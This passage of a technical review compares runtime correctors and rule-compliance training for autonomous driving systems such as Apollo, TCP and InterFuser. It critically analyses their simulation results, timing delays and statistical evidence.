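|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful runs, Apollo alone | 40 | 18 | 45 |
| Lawful runs, threshold 0 | 73 | 26 | 41 |
| Lawful runs, best threshold | 99 | 96 | 55 |
| Lawful runs, threshold 1.0 | 80 | 35 | 43 |
| Plans changed, threshold 0.9 | 7% | 4% | 8% |
| Plans changed, threshold 1.0 | 17% | 43% | 52% |

The improvements at the first two junctions are far too large to be due to chance. They also don't depend on choosing the best threshold for each junction afterwards, since a threshold of 0.7 gives 99 lawful runs at the first and 95 at the second.

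However, most of this improvement came from making the car proceed at green lights. At both junctions, Apollo had broken the law by stopping or hesitating at a green light when it had room to pass. With REDriver, the average trip through the double-lined junction fell from 71 seconds to 45. The result shows that REDriver can enforce a rule with several clauses, which emergency braking could not do, but it is weaker evidence that REDriver stops cars from running red lights.

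At the T-junction, the difference between 55 and 45 lawful runs could be due to chance, especially as 55 is the best of 13 results. Traffic there was heavy, and Apollo sometimes issued a stop command to avoid a crash. That command takes priority over the planned trajectory, so repairing the trajectory had no effect in those cases. The resulting violations count towards the miss rate *m* from the theory section, even though REDriver detected them.

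Checking and repairing a plan took little computing time, averaging less than 2.5 milliseconds and never exceeding 12. The average repair moved the trajectory by less than a metre.

### When the corrector is too cautious

With a threshold of zero, REDriver repairs the plan only once it breaks the rule, which is sometimes too late. But the threshold can also be too high, since raising it from 0.9 to 1.0 reduced the number of lawful runs from 99 to 80 at the first junction and from 96 to 35 at the second.

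This is because many lawful plans have a robustness of 1, so REDriver starts repairing them too once the threshold reaches 1. At the T-junction, the average number of repairs in a successful run rose from 32 to 234, and with thresholds of 1.0 and above, REDriver changed about 52 percent of all plans. Sun and colleagues compare such a corrector to a driver who is too scared of what might happen.

Raising the threshold by 0.1 led to seven times as many repairs for the same Apollo at the same junction. An experiment testing whether training leaves less to correct therefore has to keep the threshold fixed when it counts interventions before and after training, but a threshold that suits the old network may not suit the new one.

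The tests have other limits. Sun and colleagues assumed accurate sensor data, so they did not test what happens when the car fails to detect a traffic light. They chose scenarios in which Apollo failed more than half the time, so they could not measure how often REDriver would disturb a car that was already driving well. They counted a rule as enforced if the car obeyed it in more than half the runs, which is far too low a standard for a red light on a real road. By that standard, REDriver enforced seven of the 14 rules. They could not test the other seven because the simulator lacked the necessary functions. For instance, the simulated car did not respond to the command to switch on its fog lights.

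### Verifying a repair before using it

In *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Xing and colleagues (2024) deal with the missing guarantee by checking each repaired plan and returning it only if it obeys the rules. Their method also replaces the whole end of the plan, so the car can drive the resulting path.

The method finds the latest point on the original plan from which the car can still comply, similar to the edge of the recoverable set in the theory section. It keeps the plan up to that point and replaces the rest. In one example, a car is about to cross a stop line without the required three-second stop, and would break the rule 3 seconds into the plan. A logic solver lists ways to satisfy the rule. The first requires something that should already have happened, so no manoeuvre can achieve it. The second is to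 keep the stop line in front of the car. The software calculates that this is possible if the car starts braking at 2.4 seconds, works out which positions the car could then reach, and finds a smooth path through them.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on drone recordings of German traffic. They selected drivers who had broken a rule and had the software try to repair their trajectories. For comparison, they used a planner that calculates a completely new trajectory with the rules as constraints.

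| | Safe distance and speed limit | Stop line | Priority at a junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations repaired | 98.5% | 98.9% | 75.0% |
| Violations solved by replanning | 97.7% | 69.7% | 33.3% |
| Time to repair, one example | 127 ms | 88 ms | 193 ms |
| Time to replan, one example | 1,708 ms | 699 ms | 2,401 ms |

The replanner was at a disadvantage in the priority cases because it used a simplified shape for the area where the two cars' paths cross. That shape was often so large that no solution remained.

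A verified repair takes roughly 50 to 100 times as long as one by REDriver, though the two teams used different computers and rules. The 75 percent success rate when another car has priority matters more, because in the other quarter of cases the method finds no lawful repair and the car needs another response, such as a fail-safe trajectory. The check also covers only the plan, so a verified plan can still turn out to be unlawful if the forecast for the other car is wrong.

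### FixDrive: changing the planner after a violation

REDriver repairs the same mistake every time Apollo makes it. *FixDrive*, from a team that includes three of REDriver's four authors, uses a recording of a violation to change how Apollo plans from then on.

The software computes the robustness throughout the recording and picks out the moment of the violation and an earlier near miss, when the robustness first fell below a threshold. It sends pictures of both moments, with the traffic rule in words, to a language model, GPT-4 Turbo. The model writes a short driving rule in a restricted programming language. For example, a rule might set the cruising speed to 30 kilometres an hour when the car enters a junction on green with an obstacle within 20 metres. An engineer can read the new rule, and Apollo's planner applies it whenever its conditions hold.

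This reduces the number of violations that a hand-written planner proposes in the first place, roughly as training for compliance does for a network. The researchers compared it with REDriver in eight scenes where Apollo passed between 0 and 20 percent of runs.

| Scene | Apollo alone | REDriver | Generated repairs that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails to yield at a green light | 0% | 0% | 30% |
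| Fails to yield at a stop sign | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Enters a junction on yellow | 20% | 60% | 45% |
| Enters a junction on red | 0% | 85% | 100% |
| Stops behind an obstacle in the fast lane | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| Drives too fast in fog or rain | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Approaches a jammed junction | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Gets stuck behind a stationary vehicle | 0% | 0% | 15% |

REDriver did well in several scenes where the car had to change its speed or lane, but failed completely in four others. In the first of these four, Apollo wrongly predicted that an oncoming vehicle would not get in its way, and decided not to yield. REDriver uses the same predictions, so it detected nothing to repair. The two layers failed together, as described in the theory section, because they shared software.

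The paper counts only repairs that had already worked, so FixDrive necessarily passed every run in all eight scenes. The last column of the table is more informative. It shows that about half the generated repairs worked on average, so someone has to try each one in a simulator before using it. This is practical because a repair costs about 8 cents and takes less than 15 minutes to generate. GPT-4 Turbo is an old model by now, so the success rate is weak evidence of what current models could do.

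A repair that fixes one scene could make Apollo drive worse in others. To check this, the researchers applied all 22 repairs together in 269 standard Apollo scenarios. The number of completed trips rose from 244 to 253, and accidents fell from 9 to 8. On the trips that both versions completed, the repaired car drove slightly faster on average, but the researchers report that it sped up only when no other vehicles or pedestrians were nearby. These results are good evidence that the repairs have no serious side effects in ordinary simulated driving, but a difference of one accident doesn't show that they make the car safer.

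The experiment does not test REDriver on a repaired Apollo, so it cannot show whether the repairs left REDriver less to correct or whether REDriver would have caught the remaining mistakes.

### ProbGuard: predicting violations from past drives

A basic problem with a robustness threshold is that robustness has different units for different rules. A robustness of 0.4 may mean 0.4 metres for one rule and 0.4 metres per second for another, while a rule about whether a light is on produces only a few fixed values. Wang and Wei (2025) make this criticism of REDriver in *PROBGUARD* and propose a threshold on probability instead.

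Their monitor, ProbGuard, describes each moment of a drive by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the light is red and whether the car has stopped. From 30 recorded drives per scenario, it counts how often each combination of facts is followed by each of the others. These frequencies form a *Markov chain*, a model in which the chance of the next state depends only on the present state. ProbGuard uses the chain to calculate the probability that the car will obey the rule from then on, and warns if this falls below the threshold. In one left-turn scenario, a slow car had a 47 percent chance of colliding when no vehicle with priority was ahead, and a 57 percent chance when there was one.

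ProbGuard gave some warning before the violation in all seven of its Apollo test scenarios. The threshold affected how early the warning came and how many false alarms there were on safe drives.

| Warn if the chance of staying lawful is below | Warning before the violation | Safe drives with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.01 to 15.8 seconds | 0% |
| 50% | 0.01 to 23.0 seconds | 75% |
| 70% | 0.8 to 38.7 seconds | 100% |

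The longest warning, 38.7 seconds, came from a setting that also raised an alarm on every safe drive. At the only setting without false alarms, three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation, too late for most corrections. Probabilities make the threshold easier to interpret but do not remove the trade-off between late and unnecessary interventions.

At a threshold of 0.4, REDriver gave no warning in three of the seven scenarios. At 1.2 it warned in all seven, but in its own tests it had repaired lawful plans at thresholds in that range. Wang and Wei do not report REDriver's false alarms, so the comparison is incomplete.

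The driving experiment also measured only warnings, not whether Apollo could have used them to avoid the violation. It used only 30 drives per scenario, while the researchers calculate that estimating the probability to within 10 percentage points with 95 percent confidence would take between 185 and 1,016. Each check takes about 100 milliseconds, so they suggest running it only once every several control cycles.

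### Repairing the plans of end-to-end systems

Apollo provides its corrector with detailed forecasts, but many end-to-end systems provide only a planned path, so the corrector has to detect what is around the car. In *ARGUS*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) built such a corrector and tested it on the end-to-end systems TCP, UniAD and VAD.

ARGUS predicts where the car and everything around it will be over the next three seconds. If several of the driving system's recent plans lead to a collision or a missed stop signal, ARGUS takes over and drives with a simple car-following model, steering around obstacles where it can. It returns control once the system's plans have looked safe for a while. It also takes over when the car has been standing still for no good reason, so that the car can't avoid violations by never moving.

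The team ran ARGUS once with its own camera-based perception and once with perfect data from the CARLA simulator. The results below are from 220 short routes.

| System | Corrector | Driving score | Stop-signal violations per km | Collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | None | 39.3 | 0.21 | 8.2 |
| TCP | Camera-based | 60.2 | 0.17 | 4.3 |
| TCP | Perfect data | 64.7 | 0 | 4.2 |
| UniAD | None | 44.6 | 1.51 | 10.7 |
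| UniAD | Camera-based | 68.6 | 0.20 | 4.9 |
| UniAD | Perfect data | 75.9 | 0 | 3.9 |
| VAD | None | 43.3 | 0.41 | 10.7 |
| VAD | Camera-based | 67.0 | 0.26 | 5.2 |
| VAD | Perfect data | 71.5 | 0 | 4.1 |

With perfect data, stop-signal violations disappeared, so all those that remained with the camera-based corrector were due to perception errors. This supports the worry that a corrector's perception is much less reliable than its checking code. But perfect data about the present removed only 3 to 20 percent of the collisions that remained with the camera-based version, probably because avoiding a collision depends on what other drivers do next.

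Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that ARGUS keeps the car safe if its perception and its model of motion are accurate. Even with perfect perception, the car had about four collisions per kilometre, so the model of motion must often have been wrong. The car-following formula also uses a comfortable braking rate of 20 m/s², more than twice the 8 m/s² that the earlier examples used for hard braking.

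The paper's main result is a 150 percent average improvement in driving score. That average includes a set of long routes on which scores rose from below 1 to about 2 out of 100 and no system completed any route without a violation. The average improvement on the short routes, 54 percent, is a fairer measure.

### Commands that are safe but defeat the purpose of the trip

A corrector enforces only the rules it is given, and most of those rules concern the next few seconds. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) studies commands that are safe when issued but make the trip fail later, for example by skipping a required checkpoint, entering a restricted area or using up the fuel budget. Its monitor simulates each command several steps ahead. If the car would become unsafe or could no longer complete the trip, the monitor rejects the command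 and has the car slow down and follow its lane.

The experiments added deliberate faults to a planner's commands in a simple motorway simulator and ran each method 108 times. Without a corrector, 44 percent of trips succeeded. Three correctors that checked only driving safety, including one with the Simplex design, detected none of the trip-level faults, and 40 to 48 percent of their trips succeeded. With the new monitor, 73 percent succeeded. The comparison somewhat favours the new monitor, because the other correctors had no information about checkpoints or fuel, but it confirms that a corrector does not enforce rules missing from its list.

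Having the monitor simulate four steps ahead instead of one also reduced interventions from about 17 to about 5 per trip, because an early correction made later ones unnecessary. The share of successful trips rose from 52 to 72 percent. In the REDriver tests, by contrast, more caution led to many more interventions and less compliance. A low intervention count can therefore result from a better driver, a less cautious corrector or one that acts earlier.

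Tsai and Hariri then examined 30 trips that failed despite the monitor. The monitor had intervened in all of them, but slowing down and keeping to the lane did not prevent the failure. Detection was late or absent in only nine trips. Better detection would not have helped most of the other 21, which needed either a more capable fallback or a planner that gave fewer bad commands.

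## Simulation experiments on correcting the final control command

M4PC, the corrector by Toledo and colleagues, uses only the raw sensor data and the final control commands, so it does not need a planned trajectory, unlike the correctors in the previous section.

### How M4PC corrects a command

M4PC repeats five steps while the car drives:

1. UniAD, one of the driving systems that ARGUS corrected, finds the lanes and objects in images from several cameras, and estimates each object's position in three dimensions. M4PC uses only its perception.
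2. A program places the lanes and objects on a map seen from above and works out the relations between them, which gives the scene graph.
3. The software uses the scene graph to find the active properties.
4. The software finds the range of commands that all the active properties allow.
5. If the driving system's command is in that range, M4PC passes it on unchanged. Otherwise it sends the nearest command in the range.

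Suppose the light is red and the driving system commands 1.0, which is full throttle. The red-light property allows −1 to −0.25, so M4PC sends −0.25. If a car is also within 10 metres ahead in the lane, the property about braking for obstacles is active too, but it allows the same range, so M4PC still sends −0.25. If an engineer had given that property a stricter range of −1 to −0.5, the two ranges would overlap only from −1 to −0.5, and M4PC would send −0.5. The ranges of the two conflicting properties described earlier do not overlap, so M4PC would have no permitted command.

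Toledo and colleagues guarantee that a corrected command satisfies every active property, but they don't guarantee what the car then does. M4PC stays close to the driving system's original command by choosing the nearest allowed value, but at a red light that value is the weakest braking the rule permits. If full braking slows the car at 8 m/s² and weaker braking is proportional, a command of −0.25 slows it at 2 m/s². A car travelling at 10 m/s then needs 25 metres to stop. The car can stop in time if M4PC detects the light from far away, but not if M4PC first detects it 15 metres from the line.

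### Tests on three driving systems

Toledo and colleagues tested M4PC on TCP, InterFuser and Pylot. They had also trained TCP and InterFuser with T4PC. Pylot is a modular research platform that Gog, Kalra and colleagues present in *Pylot* (2021).

Each version made 50 drives, five on each of ten routes in CARLA's Town 05. M4PC enforced the two stop-sign properties on TCP, four about traffic lights and vehicles ahead on InterFuser, and five from both groups on Pylot. It checked the commands twice per second, using scene graphs built either from the simulator's ground truth or from camera images. The figures below are averages per drive, except for the driving score.

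| System | Scene graph used for correction | Driving score | Vehicle collisions | Red lights run | Stop signs run | Vehicle blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | No correction | 76.9 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 1.10 | 0.00 |
| TCP | Simulator-truth | 87.2 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| TCP | Camera-based | 80.0 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| InterFuser | No correction | 59.4 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
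| InterFuser | Simulator-truth | 69.7 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| InterFuser | Camera-based (paper) | 60.1 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| InterFuser | Camera-based (dissertation) | 67.8 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Pylot | No correction | 69.0 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| Pylot | Simulator-truth | 80.5 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Pylot | Camera-based | 75.4 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.00 |

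The clearest result is for TCP, which ran 55 stop signs in 50 drives without correction. With M4PC, it ran 6 using simulator-truth graphs and 10 using camera-based ones, a drop far too large to be chance. Pylot's stop-sign infractions fell from 22 to zero with simulator-truth graphs and to 12 with camera-based ones.

The driving scores are less certain. Toledo and colleagues call TCP's rise from 76.9 to 87.2 significant, but its p-value of 0.0504 is just above the usual limit of 0.05. The evidence for Pylot's rise from 69.0 to 80.5 is stronger, with a p-value of 0.0155. All the drives took place in one town in clear weather, and the 50 drives covered only ten different routes.

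### Two scores for the same experiment

InterFuser with camera-based graphs has a driving score of 60.14 in the conference paper and 67.84 in Toledo's dissertation. Its infraction figures also differ, but the results for the other versions in the paper match those in the dissertation. Neither document explains the difference.

The version of InterFuser trained with T4PC scored 64.05. Camera-based correction did worse than that according to the paper but better according to the dissertation, so the two sources support different conclusions about whether correction or training works better. In the paper, the corrected car scored less than one point above the uncorrected one.

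A gap of this size could be due to chance. Scores varied so much from drive to drive that two averages over 50 drives would often differ by 6 points or more, even if the car had not changed. If the two figures come from separate sets of drives, they are too imprecise to show whether camera-based correction or training works better on InterFuser.

### Lights that the corrector does not detect

Both documents report that camera-based correction hardly helped InterFuser at red lights. Without correction, the car ran 21 red lights in 50 drives. With correction, it ran 2 when the graphs were built from the simulator's ground truth, and 19 or 21, depending on the document, when they were built from camera images. The properties and the correction step were the same in both cases, so nearly all of the difference comes from perception.

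Toledo thinks that UniAD missed distant traffic lights. In its own published tests, UniAD was 37 percent more accurate for objects within 30 metres than for those within 50. Stop signs were probably easier because their properties apply only within 10 metres, so UniAD did not have to detect the signs from a distance.

Perception errors explain Pylot's red-light violations less well. Toledo also attributes the failure of camera-based correction on Pylot to perception, where infractions fell only from 27 to 26. But Pylot still ran 19 red lights when M4PC had perfect scene graphs, so most of these violations had another cause. Weak braking is one possibility, since −0.25 may not stop a car that is already close to the line when the light changes.

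Camera-based correction also did better than training at stop signs but worse at red lights. TCP trained with T4PC still ran 47 stop signs in 50 drives, compared with 10 for camera-based correction. InterFuser trained with T4PC had 14 red-light violations, compared with 19 or 21 for camera-based correction. The comparison uses only one trained network per system, which Toledo and colleagues picked at random from five, so another network might have given a different result.

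### Collisions after correction

TCP hit other vehicles more often with camera-based correction, 11 times instead of 5 in 50 drives. Toledo and colleagues attribute this to giving TCP only the two stop-sign properties, which they did to allow a fair comparison with T4PC. They suggest that adding properties about collisions would help.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because the version with scene graphs built from the simulator's ground truth used the same two properties and had only 2 collisions. One of the properties makes a car stopped at a stop sign accelerate if nothing is within 7 metres ahead, which may have caused collisions when the scene graph was wrong. Toledo and colleagues report that UniAD has trouble detecting very close objects. If TCP stopped behind another car and UniAD missed that car, M4PC would have overridden TCP's correct command and made the car accelerate into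 the one ahead.

Such a collision would count towards H in the formula from the theory section, which stands for the violations that the corrector causes. The published results don't show whether this happened, because they include counts of infractions but not of interventions. With so few collisions, the increase could also be due to chance.

### A check that takes 0.84 seconds

M4PC needs 0.84 seconds to check one command. Toledo breaks this down as follows:

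| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| UniAD processes the images | 0.787 seconds |
| Building the scene graph | 0.05 seconds |
| Checking the properties and correcting the command | 0.0014 seconds |

TCP takes 0.012 seconds to produce a command, so it can produce about 70 in the time M4PC takes to check one. Almost all of M4PC's delay comes from running a second perception system. REDriver's checks and repairs take only a few milliseconds because Apollo has already located the objects around the car.

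At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 12 metres in 0.84 seconds. The stop-sign properties apply only within 10 metres of the sign, so M4PC could take an image just before the car enters this zone and finish checking it only after the car has passed the sign.

The table below shows how far a car would travel if M4PC took an image exactly 10 metres from the sign and then applied full braking at 8 m/s².

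| Speed | Distance during the check | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 4.7 m | 1.9 m | 6.6 m |
| 30 km/h | 7.0 m | 4.3 m | 11.3 m |
| 50 km/h | 11.6 m | 12.1 m | 23.7 m |

At 30 kilometres an hour, the car passes the sign only because of the delay, so a faster perception network would solve the problem. At 50, even an instant corrector would fail because the car needs 12 metres to brake and the property allows only 10, so the property has to change.

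### Results that depended on a paused simulator

With a delay of 0.84 seconds, M4PC can make at most 1.19 checks per second. The experiments used two per second, which was possible only because the simulator paused while M4PC was computing. Other vehicles stood still during the pause, so each correction applied to the same situation the cameras had recorded.

Toledo repeated the camera-based tests on TCP and InterFuser with one check per second.

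| System | Correction | Driving score | Vehicle collisions | Red lights run | Stop signs run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | None | 76.9 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 1.10 |
| TCP | 2 checks per second | 80.0 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| TCP | 1 check per second | 73.0 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| InterFuser | None | 59.4 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| InterFuser | 2 checks per second | 67.8 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| InterFuser | 1 check per second | 64.1 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

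At the slower rate, most of the benefit at stop signs disappeared. TCP ran 42 stop signs in 50 drives, compared with 10 at the faster rate and 55 without correction, and its driving score fell below that of the uncorrected car. InterFuser still hit fewer pedestrians, 6 in 50 drives instead of 13, but it no longer had fewer collisions with vehicles. The paper says only that M4PC still reduced safety-critical infractions in the slower test. That is true of some infractions, but it leaves out how much of the main result was lost.

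Even this test may be too favourable. Toledo describes it as a test of how often M4PC checks, and the simulator may still have paused during each check. If it did, the images were never out of date, but in a real car they would be 0.84 seconds old by the time the correction arrived.

To include this delay, Gog and colleagues built a mode into Pylot that runs CARLA in very short steps and holds each command back until the simulated time has caught up with the computing time. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) describes a similar method, in which the car repeats its last command until the next one is ready.

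In *DriveWLA* (2026), a driving network that needed about 1.7 seconds per decision scored 41.5 when the simulator paused while the network decided, and 29.4 when the simulator kept running.

That delay affected the driving system itself. A slow corrector should do less damage, because the driving system keeps steering from fresh images. But the corrector can still react to a situation that has passed, for example by braking for a light that has turned green.

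### Cars that stop and stay there

With correction based on graphs built from the simulator's ground truth, 13 of InterFuser's 50 drives ended because the car was blocked. CARLA ends a route for this reason when the car has taken no action for 180 simulated seconds. None of InterFuser's drives ended this way without correction.

In many of these drives, a pedestrian or cyclist was stuck in front of the car. The uncorrected InterFuser would creep forward, hit them and continue along the route, while M4PC kept the car stationary. Toledo and colleagues argue that staying stopped shows M4PC puts safety first and is not a limitation, because finding a way around is the planner's job.

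They have a good point about the driving score. The 13 blocked drives covered 42 percent of the route on average, so they cannot have averaged more than 42 points. A car that hits a pedestrian but finishes the route and makes no other mistake scores 50 under either version of CARLA's formula, so hitting the pedestrian scores higher than waiting. The other 37 drives must have averaged at least 79 points, compared with 59 for all the uncorrected drives, though the blocked drives may have been on the harder routes.

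Their argument about the planner is weaker. One of InterFuser's properties requires braking whenever anything is within 10 metres ahead in the lane. A stationary car has to move forward before it can steer around a cyclist, and M4PC would overrule any command to move. So a better planner could not free the car unless the property had an exception for going around obstacles. The same problem of lawful exceptions left about a quarter of the drives unfinished here.

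Blocked cars also lower the infraction counts slightly, because a car that stops early meets fewer traffic lights. For InterFuser with simulator-truth graphs, the 13 unfinished drives cut the total distance by about 15 percent, which is far too little to explain a 90 percent drop in red-light infractions.

TCP also got blocked in 4 of 50 drives with each type of scene graph, even though it had only stop-sign properties. In the camera-based version, the blocked drives covered 18 percent of the route on average. The cause may be the pair of properties that make a car brake fully as soon as it starts to move near a stop sign.

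InterFuser got blocked less often when the corrector worked less well. The number of blocked drives was 6 or 7 with camera-based graphs, depending on the document, and 1 with only one check per second. A low number can mean that the corrector is missing obstacles, because the car then keeps moving, sometimes into a collision.

### Limits that depend on stopping distance

A more recent corrector, presented in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026), avoids several of these problems by giving up M4PC's independence from the driving system. It also moves the final command to the nearest allowed value, but it calculates the limit from the car's speed and its distance from the hazard.

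For a red light, their software first works out the highest speed from which the car could still stop at the line. With a braking rate *a* and a distance *d*, that speed is √(2ad). It then compares this with the car's actual speed *v*:

highest allowed command = (√(2ad) − v) ÷ c

where *c* is a constant that converts a difference in speed into a pedal command. The result cannot go below −1 or above 1. With *a* = 4 m/s², *c* = 5 metres per second and a car at 50 kilometres an hour, the limits would be as follows:

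| Distance to the line | Speed from which the car could stop | Highest allowed command |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 17.9 m/s | 0.80 |
| 16 m | 11.3 m/s | −0.52 |
| 8 m | 8.0 m/s | −1 (full braking) |

M4PC would send −0.25 at all three distances if the driving system commanded acceleration. The newer corrector does not intervene at 40 metres and brakes much harder close to the line. It also loosens the limit when the network's detection of a red light is uncertain, so the car does not stop suddenly for a light that may not be red.

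The software's rule for obstacles could reduce the number of blocked cars. It counts an obstacle only if the obstacle lies on the driving system's planned path. When the path bends around the obstacle, the software narrows the area it checks, so the car can pass.

The corrector reads the objects, the map of the scene and the planned path that the driving network has already calculated. This avoids the long delay of a second perception system, but works only with networks that make this information available. It also makes the two layers more likely to fail together, because a traffic light that the network misses will usually be missing from the corrector's information too. For obstacles, Patiño Idarraga and colleagues reduce this risk by using radar to detect anything solid on the path, even if the network has not recognised what it is.

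The corrector was tested on TransFuser v6, a recent end-to-end system, in simulated situations chosen to be rare or unfamiliar. The success rate rose by 15 percent and safety-critical collisions fell by up to 53 percent, which is good independent evidence that correcting the final command can work. But the average driving score stayed the same even though more drives succeeded, so some of the other drives probably scored lower than before.

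## Simulation experiments that use both

Only one experiment has directly tested the claim that training and correction are complementary. In the dissertation, Toledo ran M4PC on networks already trained with T4PC. The experiment covered TCP and InterFuser but not Pylot, whose hand-written parts T4PC cannot train. The conference paper by Toledo and colleagues omits these results.

The set-up was the same as for M4PC alone, and both methods used the same properties, two about stop signs for TCP and four about traffic lights and vehicles ahead for InterFuser. Each car was tested with neither method, with training only, with correction only and with both. The networks without T4PC had received extra training on the same recordings, but without the properties.

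### Driving scores

| System | Scene graphs for correction | Neither | Training only | Correction only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | Simulator-truth | 76.9 | 78.2 | 87.2 | 95.3 |
| TCP | Camera-based | 76.9 | 78.2 | 80.0 | 80.7 |
| InterFuser | Simulator-truth | 59.4 | 64.1 | 69.7 | 63.2 |
| InterFuser | Camera-based | 59.4 | 64.1 | 67.8 | 66.5 |

With both rule training and correction, TCP scored 95.3, the highest score in the dissertation. The rise from 76.9 is too large to be due to chance. The rise from 87.2 with correction only is less certain, because scores varied so much between drives that chance would produce a gap of that size about one time in twenty.

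Only about 2 of those 8 points can come from stop signs, the one thing both layers targeted. An otherwise perfect drive loses 20 points for running a stop sign. The car with both methods ran 1 stop sign in 50 drives instead of 6, which adds at most 100 points across the 50 drives, or 2 per drive. It also ran no red lights instead of 3, and got blocked once instead of four times. A drive that ends soon after the start scores close to zero, so three fewer blocked drives could add as much as 6 points to the average. Two more collisions with vehicles offset some of these gains.

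InterFuser with simulator-truth graphs scored 6.5 points lower with both methods than with correction only, and slightly lower than with training only. The 6.5-point gap could easily be due to chance, because InterFuser's scores varied even more than TCP's. The result is therefore weak evidence that combining the methods does harm, but it shows no sign of a benefit.

Toledo attributes the low score to blocked drives, which rose from none with training alone to 12 of 50 with both training and correction. This explains why adding the corrector did not raise the retrained car's score, but not why that car scored lower than the original under the same corrector, since the original was blocked 13 times. The retrained InterFuser scored lower partly because it was slow. It ran out of time on 9 drives without correction and 5 with it, compared with 3 without and 1 with for the original network.

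### What independent layers would give

If the two methods worked independently, the corrector would prevent the same share of violations whichever network it supervised. The number of violations with both would then be

(training only × correction only) ÷ neither

For TCP with simulator-truth graphs, correction alone cut stop-sign infractions from 1.10 per drive to 0.12, and training alone cut them to 0.94. If correction left the same 11 percent of infractions in the trained car, the car with both would have had 0.94 × 0.12 ÷ 1.10 = 0.10 per drive, but it had only 0.02.

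The same calculation for InterFuser's red lights gives 0.28 × 0.04 ÷ 0.42 = 0.03 violations per drive, but the car ran 0.14 red lights per drive. For TCP's stop signs with camera-based graphs, it gives 0.94 × 0.20 ÷ 1.10 = 0.17, but the car ran 0.50 stop signs per drive. In terms of the two-layer formula from the theory section, the calculation assumes that training doesn't change the corrector's miss rate and that the corrector causes no violations itself.

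The table applies it to every kind of violation that the properties were meant to reduce, as totals over 50 drives.

| Violation | Scene graphs | Neither | Training only | Correction only | Both, expected | Both, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP, stop signs | Simulator-truth | 55 | 47 | 6 | 5.1 | 1 |
| TCP, stop signs | Camera-based | 55 | 47 | 10 | 8.5 | 25 |
| InterFuser, red lights | Simulator-truth | 21 | 14 | 2 | 1.3 | 7 |
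| InterFuser, red lights | Camera-based | 21 | 14 | 19 | 12.7 | 16 |
| InterFuser, vehicle collisions | Simulator-truth | 32 | 36 | 17 | 19.1 | 22 |
| InterFuser, vehicle collisions | Camera-based | 32 | 36 | 20 | 22.5 | 28 |
| InterFuser, pedestrian collisions | Simulator-truth | 13 | 9 | 5 | 3.5 | 6 |
| InterFuser, pedestrian collisions | Camera-based | 13 | 9 | 4 | 2.8 | 6 |

In seven of the eight rows, the car with both methods had more violations than expected if the two methods worked independently. In six, it had more than the car with correction only, so T4PC training appears to have made the corrected car slightly worse.

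TCP's excellent result with simulator-truth graphs is based on 1 stop sign against an expected 6, and InterFuser's poor result at red lights on 7 against an expected 2. With counts this small, either gap could be due to chance, and the expected values are uncertain too because they come from equally small counts. The gap between 25 and 10 stop signs for TCP is harder to attribute to chance, which would produce a gap that wide only about one time in fifty. But the table's eight rows give eight chances for such a gap to appear, and the rows share the same networks and drives.

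In the camera-based rows for InterFuser, whether using both methods beats correction only also depends on which document has the right figures for correction only. In the conference paper's figures, the car with both methods scores 66.5 and runs 16 red lights, while the car with correction only scores 60.1 and runs 21. With the dissertation's figures, the car with both methods scores slightly lower than the one with correction only.

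### New kinds of failure after retraining

If training only removes errors, a corrector's miss rate can still rise, as the theory section showed, but the number of errors it misses cannot. With simulator-truth graphs, the corrector let through 2 red-light violations by the original InterFuser and 7 by the retrained one. The camera-based corrector let through 10 stop-sign violations by the original TCP and 25 by the retrained one. Unless these increases are chance, the retrained networks made errors that the original ones had not made.

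Toledo reports that InterFuser's failures changed after retraining. The original network typically hit other vehicles head-on. M4PC could prevent many of these collisions because one property requires braking for anything within 10 metres ahead in the lane. The retrained network more often collided sideways, which no property covered. M4PC removed 47 percent of the original network's vehicle collisions but only 39 percent of the retrained network's.

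Toledo does not give separate counts for head-on and sideways collisions. But training alone did not reduce the total, which was 36 compared with 32, so if there were fewer head-on collisions, there must have been more sideways ones. The properties may have contributed. Two of the four require the car to accelerate, one at a green light and one on a clear road, and both depend only on what is ahead in the car's own lane. A network trained on them may learn to set off whenever its own lane is clear, even if another car is crossing from the side.

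The retrained InterFuser more often failed to stop when a traffic light suddenly turned red. Five violations happened at exactly the same place on different drives, and the original network had stopped there. Toledo drove each route five times, so the car may have failed at that junction every time. If those five violations are among the seven in the table, that junction accounts for the whole difference between the car with both methods and the car with correction only.

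Toledo's explanation is that the red-light property does not explicitly cover abrupt changes. Strictly speaking it does, because its precondition becomes true as soon as the light turns yellow. The postcondition is more likely the problem, because its braking command of −0.25 may be too weak to stop a car already near the line. The original network presumably braked harder on its own.

T4PC may also have trained the network to brake gently. The property loss falls to zero once the command reaches −0.25, so it doesn't train the network to brake harder when the line is close. If so, the poor choice of −0.25 weakened both the training and the correction while driving.

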